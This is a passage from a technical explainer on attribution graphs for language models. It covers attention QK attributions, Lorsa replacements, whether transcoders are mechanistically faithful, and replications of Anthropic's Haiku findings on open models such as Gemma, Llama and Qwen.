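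The method made less progress on the World War II question. The heads that carry the letter B generally tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this mechanism by suppressing these features on the tokens for option B and adding them to those for A or C, and they report that the results support it.

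The repaired graph shows how Haiku got from the correct option to its letter, but still not how it identified 1945 as the correct year. The "correct answer" features on 1945 receive input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features on the question itself. Error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

### The same inputs through different heads

One of the new case studies shows that frozen attention can also mislead a reader who finds a plausible path. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

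In the yellow case, the answer traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and in the red case to one for discordant statements. Both features get strong input from features on "banana", and those inputs don't differ in a way that explains the opposite answers. The difference lies in which attention heads attend to "banana". The heads that the researchers call concordance heads do so when the colour fits, and the discordance heads do so when it doesn't.

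A graph that adds up all the heads hides this difference. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' QK circuits, Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The scaled output of a single head was sometimes enough to change the answer. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model first computes the sum.

Other Anthropic researchers have since used QK attributions to study rhyme, in a 2026 post on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". A head that copies exact text would attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, but the feature interactions behind this head's attention involve a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line.

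### What QK attributions leave out

QK attributions explain a score, but the attention pattern also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 1 and 0, raising the second score to 3 would cut the first token's weight from 0.84 to 0.49 without changing anything about that token. The method computes attributions for every position, including negative ones, but it doesn't automatically flag cases where a head attended to one token because something lowered the score of another. An analyst has to look for such effects by hand.

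The method has its own error terms, and they compound. If features account for 80% of what matters to the score on each side, pairs of features account for only 64% of the score (0.8 × 0.8), and the rest involves an error on at least one side. An analyst can see these terms in the list, but the completeness and replacement scores as originally defined don't count them, because they are part of the explanation of an edge rather than edges themselves.

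Kamath and colleagues also tried two other designs. One keeps transcoders for the MLPs and adds autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, and the other uses a transcoder-like replacement for attention. Both accumulated more error from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

### Replacing the attention layers

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has nevertheless pursued a full replacement, using Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa to predict an attention layer's output from its input. Lorsa does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP.

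The motivation is that an ordinary head can do several unrelated jobs, and a single job can be spread over several heads. About 25% of the units learned by He and colleagues were spread over more than one original head. For example, a unit in the small model Pythia-160M that predicts a repeated "you" is split almost equally between two heads in the same layer. An explanation of either head's QK circuit alone would be incomplete, and the head's other jobs could distort it.

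Lorsa therefore uses far more heads than the original, and only a few of them are active at once:

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active Lorsa heads per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

Each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, so its output is a single number that an analyst can break down by source token. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in the Llama model carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

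In an automated test of how easily a language model could explain the units, Lorsa heads did better than autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. In the Llama model, though, each group of 128 heads shares one set of QK weights, because giving heads smaller QK circuits of their own hurt performance. So an analyst can say what an individual head writes with more confidence than why it attends where it does. He and colleagues also failed in early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers, as the two sets of heads do in the "Aunt Sally" example.

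Lorsa also makes errors. They correlate in both size and direction with the errors of sparse autoencoders trained on the same attention layer, which suggests that the two methods miss some of the same things. A graph that uses Lorsa would need error nodes for the attention layers as well as the MLPs to match the original model exactly.

Replacing the attention heads could lower a graph's scores even as the graph explains more, because it exposes whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. When attention is frozen, everything the heads carry counts as explained. A frozen-attention graph with a replacement score of 0.6 is therefore not necessarily more complete than a Lorsa graph with 0.5.

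OpenMOSS combines Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's attention graphs for Qwen 3 (1.7B) are based on this model. Lin and colleagues explain that triangles in these graphs represent attention units and circles represent transcoder features. Clicking on a triangle shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both individually and in pairs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the units under a name that indicates about 16,000 per layer, with 64 active per token.

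Neither page gives completeness or replacement scores or mentions error nodes, so readers can't easily judge how much of the computation these graphs capture. The graphs are a clear improvement for someone who wants to know why information moved, but the model is small, and outsiders can't apply the method to Haiku.

### Changing the model instead

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) avoids some of the complexity by training the model further so that it attends to fewer tokens. In one case, five heads did what had previously taken more than forty. On average, the graphs needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than those of ordinary GPT-2. But the graphs describe the retrained model, where the causes of attention may differ from those in the original.

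Researchers are also still working out how to interpret QK circuits. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Their method splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, and a head attends strongly where the query and key align in one of them.

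None of these methods for attention recovers silent features. QK attributions and Lorsa graphs are also built from active units, so if a familiar name switches off a "can't answer" feature, that feature is missing from them, as it is from the original graphs. Finding it still requires a second prompt on which it is active.

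## Mechanistic faithfulness: whether the substitute works as the original does

An attribution graph could be wrong even if researchers found every silent feature, explained every attention pattern and trained a transcoder that left no error. The graph shows the steps by which the transcoder computes each MLP output, but the original MLP may compute the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent to which the two work alike mechanistic faithfulness. They test it by making the same change inside both models and comparing the downstream effects.

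### Same output, different steps

Different sorting algorithms put a list in the same order by different procedures. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this comparison to explain what changed when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder only describes what a model's activations contain. Poor features make that description awkward, but they don't mislead anyone about how the model computes. A transcoder stands in for a computation, so it can mislead people about how the model works even if its features are readable and its error is low.

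Training limits how far the transcoder and the model can diverge, because the transcoder has to match the original after every layer, not only at the end. Olah points out that two sorting programs would probably have to be the same program if their memory agreed after every step. But one MLP layer combines the work of many neurons, so the transcoder and the model could still use different methods within a layer.

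A low error therefore doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has found the model's true components. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers trained a transcoder on a model whose components they already knew. The normalized error was only 0.01, but the vectors that the features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465, so transcoders may still be the better tool.

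### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah's toy model is a small network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so each input has one neuron for positive values and another for negative values. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learns almost exactly the same neurons.

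Olah then repeated one example, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, many times in the transcoder's training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants. This feature responds to $p$ as a whole and writes out $p$ as a whole. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The original network has nothing like it and treats the three 1s separately.

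The sparsity penalty explains why the datapoint feature appears. The transcoder needs three active features to handle $p$ by the original's method, but only one if it uses a datapoint feature. Olah found that the amount of memorization depends on the product of $p$'s frequency and the penalty's strength.

A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Set $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and ignore negative inputs. Suppose the transcoder's feature for the first input is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, with matching features for the second and third. (In Olah's experiment, the features for these inputs also shifted so that they stay off when the input is $p$.) The two networks then give these results for the first three numbers:

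| Input | Original | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If nonzero inputs are rare, inputs like the last two almost never occur in training, so they add little to the average error. An attribution graph for $p$ would have no error nodes and perfect scores, but it would show a single feature recognising the whole pattern, which isn't how the original network works.

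Language models do memorize some texts, and a datapoint feature is correct if the model has memorized the same text. But a feature for a well-known passage looks the same whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. The work shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful in this way, but does not measure how often this happens in language models.

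### Matching the Jacobian

The third row of the table suggests a way to detect the problem. Raising the first input slightly should raise only the first output, but in the transcoder it raises all three. A layer's Jacobian is the table of all such effects, with one entry for each pair of input and output. Olah proposes adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

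This is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Calculating it in full would take an enormous amount of compute, so Olah estimates it by comparing how the two layers respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three inputs in $p$ were still slightly wrong.

A transcoder could satisfy this penalty without becoming more faithful. Features with large weights can strongly affect the Jacobian while being barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. The tanh penalty that Anthropic uses discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

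Superposition creates a different problem, because it means a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. If a model spreads a concept over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large effect for that concept and nine small ones for other concepts that those neurons help represent. Only the large effect matters on that input, so it isn't obvious how close a match researchers should aim for.

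Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in Gemma 3 (4B) and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. These features also reached about 0.3 on their own, while the other features reached only about 0.05.

Superposition could explain part of the shortfall from a perfect match. It is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the two groups, because the other features are supposed to capture concepts spread over several neurons.

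Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in one of their two training setups, the other features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between a feature's encoder before and after training. In the other setup, most active features moved a long way, so the result depends on how researchers train the transcoder.

Neuron features did well on a more direct test. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 (8B) to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match them. Removing these features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

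Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron features make up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes in the last third of a model's layers, for all but one of the transcoders they tested. In early layers, the share is at most a third. Readers may therefore have somewhat more reason to trust the late steps of a PLT graph than the early ones. But Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only Jacobians, which describe the effects of very small changes, and didn't test whether the match holds for larger interventions.

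### A transcoder that skips a step

Olah's example involves one layer. A CLT can also go wrong between layers, because its features write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand.

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

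$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The network works in two steps. If a is true and b is false, $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. In the second layer, each true XOR adds 1 to the sum, so $i$ is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs with a strong enough sparsity penalty reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features. Four each respond to one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detect that one XOR is false and cancel the corresponding values.

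PLTs trained on the same network reproduced its mechanism. Each PLT feature writes only to its own layer's output, so the second-layer transcoder had to compute the answer from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

A CLT graph of this network would show the inputs leading to the answer in one step. If the network worked that way, cutting the connection between its two layers would make no difference, but the network can't produce the answer without that connection.

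Anthropic's penalty is low for such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated vector has length √9 = 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 9. The tanh function increases the single feature's advantage when features are strongly active. A TopK design limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize extra decoders.

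Results from language models fit this explanation. In GPT-2, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In graphs of Gemma 2 (2B), nearly all the CLT's contributions to the answer came from the first two layers, while the PLTs' contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. The two kinds of transcoder also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 completes a software licence.

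But a CLT that works properly should also rely heavily on early layers, since it collapses chains of amplification into early features. A feature that replaces nine rounds of amplification can look just like one that skips nine steps of reasoning, so a large share of early features doesn't prove the CLT is unfaithful. The ICML paper calls its evidence from language models "preliminary".

Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related pattern in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.2 (1B). The more a feature relies on writing to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but call the evidence preliminary. It is rather weak, because a feature that stands for neurons in several layers may not closely resemble any one of them.

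Someone with the original model can test the two explanations by breaking the link between the layers. The behaviour should stay much the same if later layers only amplify a concept, but disappear if a later layer turns an intermediate result into something new.

### Objections to the toy model

A lookup table can cover all sixteen inputs. A language model receives too many different inputs for that, so a CLT may have to learn the intermediate steps. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, but their theory doesn't require a complete lookup table. A CLT could take shortcuts on common patterns and be faithful elsewhere.

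One reader of the work wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the original give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. A shortcut written by hand shows how this could happen:

$$i' = \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$
$$\qquad + \;\text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3)$$

Each term responds to one of the four combinations that make the expression true, and $i'$ equals $i$ on all 16 inputs. Now take $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$. In the original network, $e$ is 2 and $i$ is 1. The shortcut gives 0. (The CLT that the researchers trained has different weights, so it may fail on other inputs.)

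The same reader cares about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions of this kind. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful substitute should behave like the original on new data, but argued that faithfulness requires more. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. An explanation of how one works would be wrong for the other.

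Both positions are reasonable, and which one matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who wants to predict whether a model will refuse a strange request only needs the substitute to give the same result as the model on such requests, but checking whether the model did the calculation it wrote down requires knowing the steps it took.

Another reader asked why a one-layer solution should count as unfaithful if a single MLP layer can do the whole task. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, so no one-layer CLT can be faithful to it. The CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, so perfect reconstruction isn't the goal.

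### How well the graphs predict changes

Nobody has a list of the true steps a language model takes, so researchers have to test faithfulness by intervening. As in the kind of test that supports pruning by influence, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts. This time they compared the change in each later feature with the influence the graph assigns to that pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order. Few pairs had a lot of influence in the graph but little effect in the experiment, or the reverse.

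This is good evidence that influence in the graph corresponds to something real in the model. But the measure ignores whether a feature went up or down, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether the graph's effect sizes are accurate. The correlation also pools pairs that have a direct edge with pairs connected only through other features. As explained below, the experiment is bound to confirm most direct edges, so the correlation for indirect effects alone could be lower.

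Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. They made the same change at one token position in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in activations layer by layer. In some runs they altered an earlier feature, and in others they added a random vector or the direction to which a feature responds. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. (The detailed results give a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for the similarity.)

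Assuming the error is relative to the squared length of the real change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means the error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even if the predicted change has the best possible size. So at this stage most of the error comes from the direction of the predicted change.

The match gets much worse over later layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model freezes the factors that rescale activations before each layer. In the original model, these factors adjust after a change and can keep the change from growing.

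The test also froze attention in both models, so it doesn't count any differences that would arise if the attention patterns could respond.

Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they had lower reconstruction error and better completeness and replacement scores. A developer who used only those measures to choose a CLT could end up with a less faithful one.

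PLTs were about as good as CLTs at predicting the direction of changes. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster. If CLTs often skipped important steps in 18L, we might expect PLTs to have a clearer advantage. The test can't settle this because it averages over many changes, so a few skipped steps would hardly affect the result.

These results seem at odds with Anthropic's case studies, in which interventions usually had the predicted effects. One reason is that the case studies use a much weaker test. The researchers typically change a whole supernode at once and check whether other supernodes and the output go up or down. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at "a very coarse level". They write that a graph would ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects every other feature.

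### What an intervention can prove

Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Researchers suppress A in the original model, and B falls. As with the acronym graph, this result was almost certain in advance because the edge from A to B is direct, so it does little to confirm the graph.

B's activation is a fixed function of the residual stream. To suppress A, the researchers subtract a multiple of A's decoder vector from the MLP outputs, and with attention frozen, this change reaches B by multiplication and addition. In the earlier example, A's activation is 4, B's is 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, so setting A to 0 must lower B by 2, to 1. At no step in this calculation could the original MLPs behave differently from the transcoder.

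The experiment becomes informative at C, because the original MLPs have to respond to the change around B as the transcoder would. If B is only an artefact of the transcoder, they may not respond that way, and C could stay the same.

The XOR network shows how an intervention can appear to confirm a false graph. When the expression is true, one CLT feature writes both the intermediate values and the answer. If a researcher suppresses this feature in both layers, the answer disappears, as the CLT graph predicts. But this intervention removes the answer directly, so the answer would disappear whether or not the graph was correct.

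A better test would remove only what the feature writes to the first layer and let the original second layer run. According to the CLT graph, the answer should remain, because the feature writes it separately. But in the original network the answer disappears, because the second layer no longer receives the intermediate values.

An intervention is also more convincing if the graph predicts what will not change. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36. The later features for a sum ending in 5 weakened, but the features for a sum near 92 were mostly unchanged. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95.

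The answer 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By that logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two paths but couldn't reliably predict the exact answer.

Failed interventions are hard to interpret too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes two problems that affect causal experiments on neural networks in general, one of which is redundancy. If either of two groups of features is enough to make a model refuse a request, suppressing only one group changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the group plays no part in the refusal.

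The other problem is that an effect doesn't always carry through a chain. Suppose a model answers "Austin" as long as a "Texas" feature is above 2, and the feature is currently at 5. Suppressing "Dallas" lowers "Texas" to 3, and suppressing "Texas" changes the answer, so both links are real. But suppressing "Dallas" doesn't change the answer, because "Texas" is still above 2. Confirming each link separately therefore doesn't show that the whole chain matters to the output.

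### Strong changes and favourable layers

Setting a feature to zero often had little effect on the output, so Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to get a clear effect. When they added a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often made it much stronger than it would normally be.

They suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graphs, but that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. Similar features often share a role, so suppressing some of them leaves others in place. Their intervention method can also miss part of a feature's effect.

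A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to many layers, and changing what it writes to each one could count the same effect twice. If a feature's output at layer 2 causes the original model to produce something at layer 3, the CLT may also have the feature write that same thing to layer 3 directly. To avoid double-counting, the researchers hold MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers. But this blocks knock-on effects within the range, and the feature's contributions to later layers stay unchanged.

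These are plausible reasons for a weak effect when a feature is set to zero, but a simpler explanation is that the feature may matter less than the graph suggests. Stronger changes don't help much in deciding between these explanations. In the example with A and B, setting A to zero lowers B's input by 2. Setting A to −5 times its value lowers it by 12, six times as much, and puts the model in a state that ordinary text might never produce. If the output changes only then, the experiment shows that the feature *can* affect the answer, but not that it did so on the original prompt.

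In the acronym example, the researchers picked the range of layers with the largest effect, which also makes the effects look larger. The largest of several effects will usually be larger than a typical one, even if the differences between them are partly due to chance.

They could reduce this problem by choosing the range and strength on some prompts and measuring the effect on others. They could also run the same search on random features, as Birardi and Paulo did in their test on state capitals. If random features never produce the same effect, the search alone can't explain the result.

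### Training for faithfulness

Neither training loss rewards faithfulness, so Ameisen and colleagues can only check it after training. They acknowledge that a CLT may sometimes take an unfaithful shortcut, replacing an MLP's computation with a simpler approximation that is usually right. Researchers have suggested several changes, including Jacobian matching, which would discourage some of these shortcuts.

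The XOR network study suggests penalizing each decoder separately to stop CLTs from skipping steps. A feature that writes to nine layers would then incur a penalty of about 9 instead of 3, the same as nine features. The study describes this as the most promising fix but doesn't test it. Someone who had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers and made the penalty harder to tune.

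They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers and a limit of five, one feature in every layer would need about 400 decoders in total instead of 3,200, so training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip a step within its five layers, and the graph would need a chain of features for any concept that the model amplifies over more than five layers.

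Other proposals change the transcoder itself. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) describes an early version of a different architecture. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the usual architecture but initialize each feature's encoder in the direction of a real neuron, with a little noise, instead of in a random direction. In one layer of Gemma 3 (4B), this raised the share of features whose encoders resemble a neuron from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

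Starting features close to neurons makes them easier to relate to the original model, but it doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. A feature may stay near its neuron because training put little pressure on it to move, so its closeness is weaker evidence than if it had reached the neuron from a random start. Researchers would still have to check by intervention whether the model uses the feature as the graph shows.

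## How replications on open models have fared

Replications of attribution graphs on open models answer three different questions:

- Does the method still work when other people write the code?
- Do the mechanisms that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku turn up in other models?
- Does a different transcoder give the same explanation of the same behaviour?

These replications don't re-check any graph of Haiku. If Gemma 2 activates a "Texas" feature as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin", we learn that language models can work this way and that attribution graphs can show it. That makes Anthropic's account of Haiku more plausible, but Haiku could still have reached the answer another way.

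### Re-running the method with new code

The method works outside Anthropic. EleutherAI's Attribute and Goodfire's internal version are separate implementations. The *circuit-tracer* library is less independent, because two of the four people who wrote its paper, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, also led Anthropic's original work.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes one outside attempt in detail. The researchers trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, using 100 million tokens of web text. With 79 features active per token, it reached a token accuracy of 59%, which they consider consistent with Anthropic's results. (The nearest figure for 18L is 50%, but that comes from a deeper model and a deliberately difficult set of tokens.)

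Draye and colleagues later trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 (1B), with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explain roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, again in line with earlier work. Their library, CLT-Forge, passes the CLT to *circuit-tracer* to compute the graph, so their work gives new evidence about training but not about the graph algorithm.

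Resource demands still keep most outside work small. The activations for that one Llama run would fill about 20 terabytes, or 4 after compression. In March 2026, Draye and colleagues still described published applications of CLTs as limited.

Groups have also tried the method on image models, with mixed results. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs of an image model with transcoders. The model performed nearly as well as the original when only late layers were replaced, but worse when the replacement covered every layer and every part of the image. CLTs and PLTs did about equally well, whereas CLTs usually have an advantage in language models.

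*DifFRACT* built graphs for FLUX.1 [schnell], which generates an image over several steps. The graphs showed the prompt mattering most in early steps and the emerging image mattering more later, a shift researchers already knew about. They also showed features behind the model's preference for certain colours. Both results replicated in FLUX.1 [dev], a sister model, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5, from another company, only the direction of the effects matched.

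A reader can't always tell how well such a transfer went. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained new transcoders for Gemma 3 (4B), which accepts images and text. The paper lists tokens, features and logits as the nodes of its graphs, but no error nodes, so the graphs don't show how much the transcoders missed.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Anthropic's introductory example has held up best. Hanna and colleagues made a graph of the Dallas question for Gemma 2 (2B), using a CLT with 2.5 million features, and found a group of Texas features between the city and its state capital. When they asked about Oakland instead, the graph contained California features.

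They then tried to make Gemma treat Dallas as a Californian city. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, changing only layers 16 to 21. For the wording "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the probabilities of the next token changed as follows:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
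| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | not in the top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

Gemma's top answer changed to Sacramento, the capital of California, as expected from the graph. "San" probably rose because several Californian city names begin with it, so the features also seem to promote Californian places more generally.

The changes were much larger than any the features normally undergo, and this demonstration has no control with random features. Birardi and Paulo's test on the same model included such a control, which never produced the intended answer.

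According to Lindsey and colleagues, the Gemma graph, like Haiku's, also has a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. A model could use such a shortcut to answer correctly without identifying the state. The intervention shows that the state features can override the shortcut when amplified tenfold, but it doesn't show how much each route contributes without intervention.

The intermediate step also appears without a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 (8B) that map a city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer. The Texas step is therefore unlikely to be only a product of transcoder training.

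### Languages, clauses and line lengths

Anthropic reported that Haiku has separate features for the concept it is about to express and the language it will use. Hanna and colleagues found the same division in Gemma 2 (2B), this time with PLTs. Their graph for the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays") has one set of features for basketball and another for Spanish.

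Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their values throughout the text, it produced "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the subject was still basketball, which fits the graph. However, the paper shows only one continuation for each condition.

Lindsey and colleagues also link to a Gemma graph for a French question about the opposite of "petit" (small), similar to one Anthropic gave Haiku in several languages. The graph is only an illustration so far, because they report no intervention to test it.

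Some results on open models reproduce findings from other interpretability methods rather than findings about Haiku. One example involves fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed, as when the sentence continues "he was arrested", or the subject of a new clause, as when it continues "was discarded". In Llama 3.2 (1B), features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence influence which reading the model favors, and changing them changes how the model continues the fragment.

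How models find rhymes is less clear. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the actual rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the models really combine several rough rules or whether the transcoder has split one feature into pieces.

Anthropic researchers had also found features in Haiku that track how many characters the model has written on the current line, which helps determine when it starts a new one. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 (4B) and, in one layer, found eight that each peak clearly at a certain line length. Seven of the eight each closely follow the activity of a single neuron. The finding therefore carries over to another model, and in most cases the pattern also appears in individual neurons, which can be observed without a transcoder.

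### Planning ahead

Anthropic's result on poetry has replicated only in part. In the original study, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and changing them affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say that a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from a model's activations isn't enough, since the model may not use that information.

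Their simplest task requires a model to prepare only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should choose "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did so for "an". The two smallest always chose "a".

In the largest model's graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". The researchers tested this in three ways:

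- Where a model had answered correctly, they set its planning features to zero. This lowered the probability of the correct article.
- Where a model had failed, they multiplied the planning features by five. This raised the probability, whereas amplifying random features did not help.
- They changed the planning features again but held all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the features now hurt as often as it helped.

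The first two effects appeared almost entirely in the "an" cases, where the model has to go against its usual choice. The third test is the most informative about the graph. If the "accountant" features promoted "an" directly, holding other features fixed would have made little difference, so the result supports the graph's indirect path.

A second task, choosing between "is" and "are" before a number, gave similar results. Choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful.

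Hanna and Ameisen tested rhyming with 985 opening lines written by a larger Qwen model. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme, or 80% if matching vowels counted. Its graphs suggest it writes most of the second line without much planning. Near the end, features for the approaching line break make it attend to the end of the first line and copy information about the sound it needs to match.

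To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added strongly amplified features for a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning, since changing the features at the end of one line affected the last word of the next.

Steering the model towards a new rhyme also changed the earlier words in the second line, but those changes didn't clearly prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and altered second lines, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case. If the altered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when completing them.

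The larger models did show some planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often produced a whole phrase that suited the word. But these features were rare in the couplets, and the effect depended heavily on how strongly the researchers activated them.

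The two models may differ because Haiku is more capable or because Anthropic trained it differently. The tools may also explain some of the difference. Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs where Anthropic used a large CLT, and their rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them. Their results show that not all models that can rhyme plan in the way reported for Haiku, but they can't show whether Anthropic's graph of Haiku is right.

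### Two explanations of a software licence

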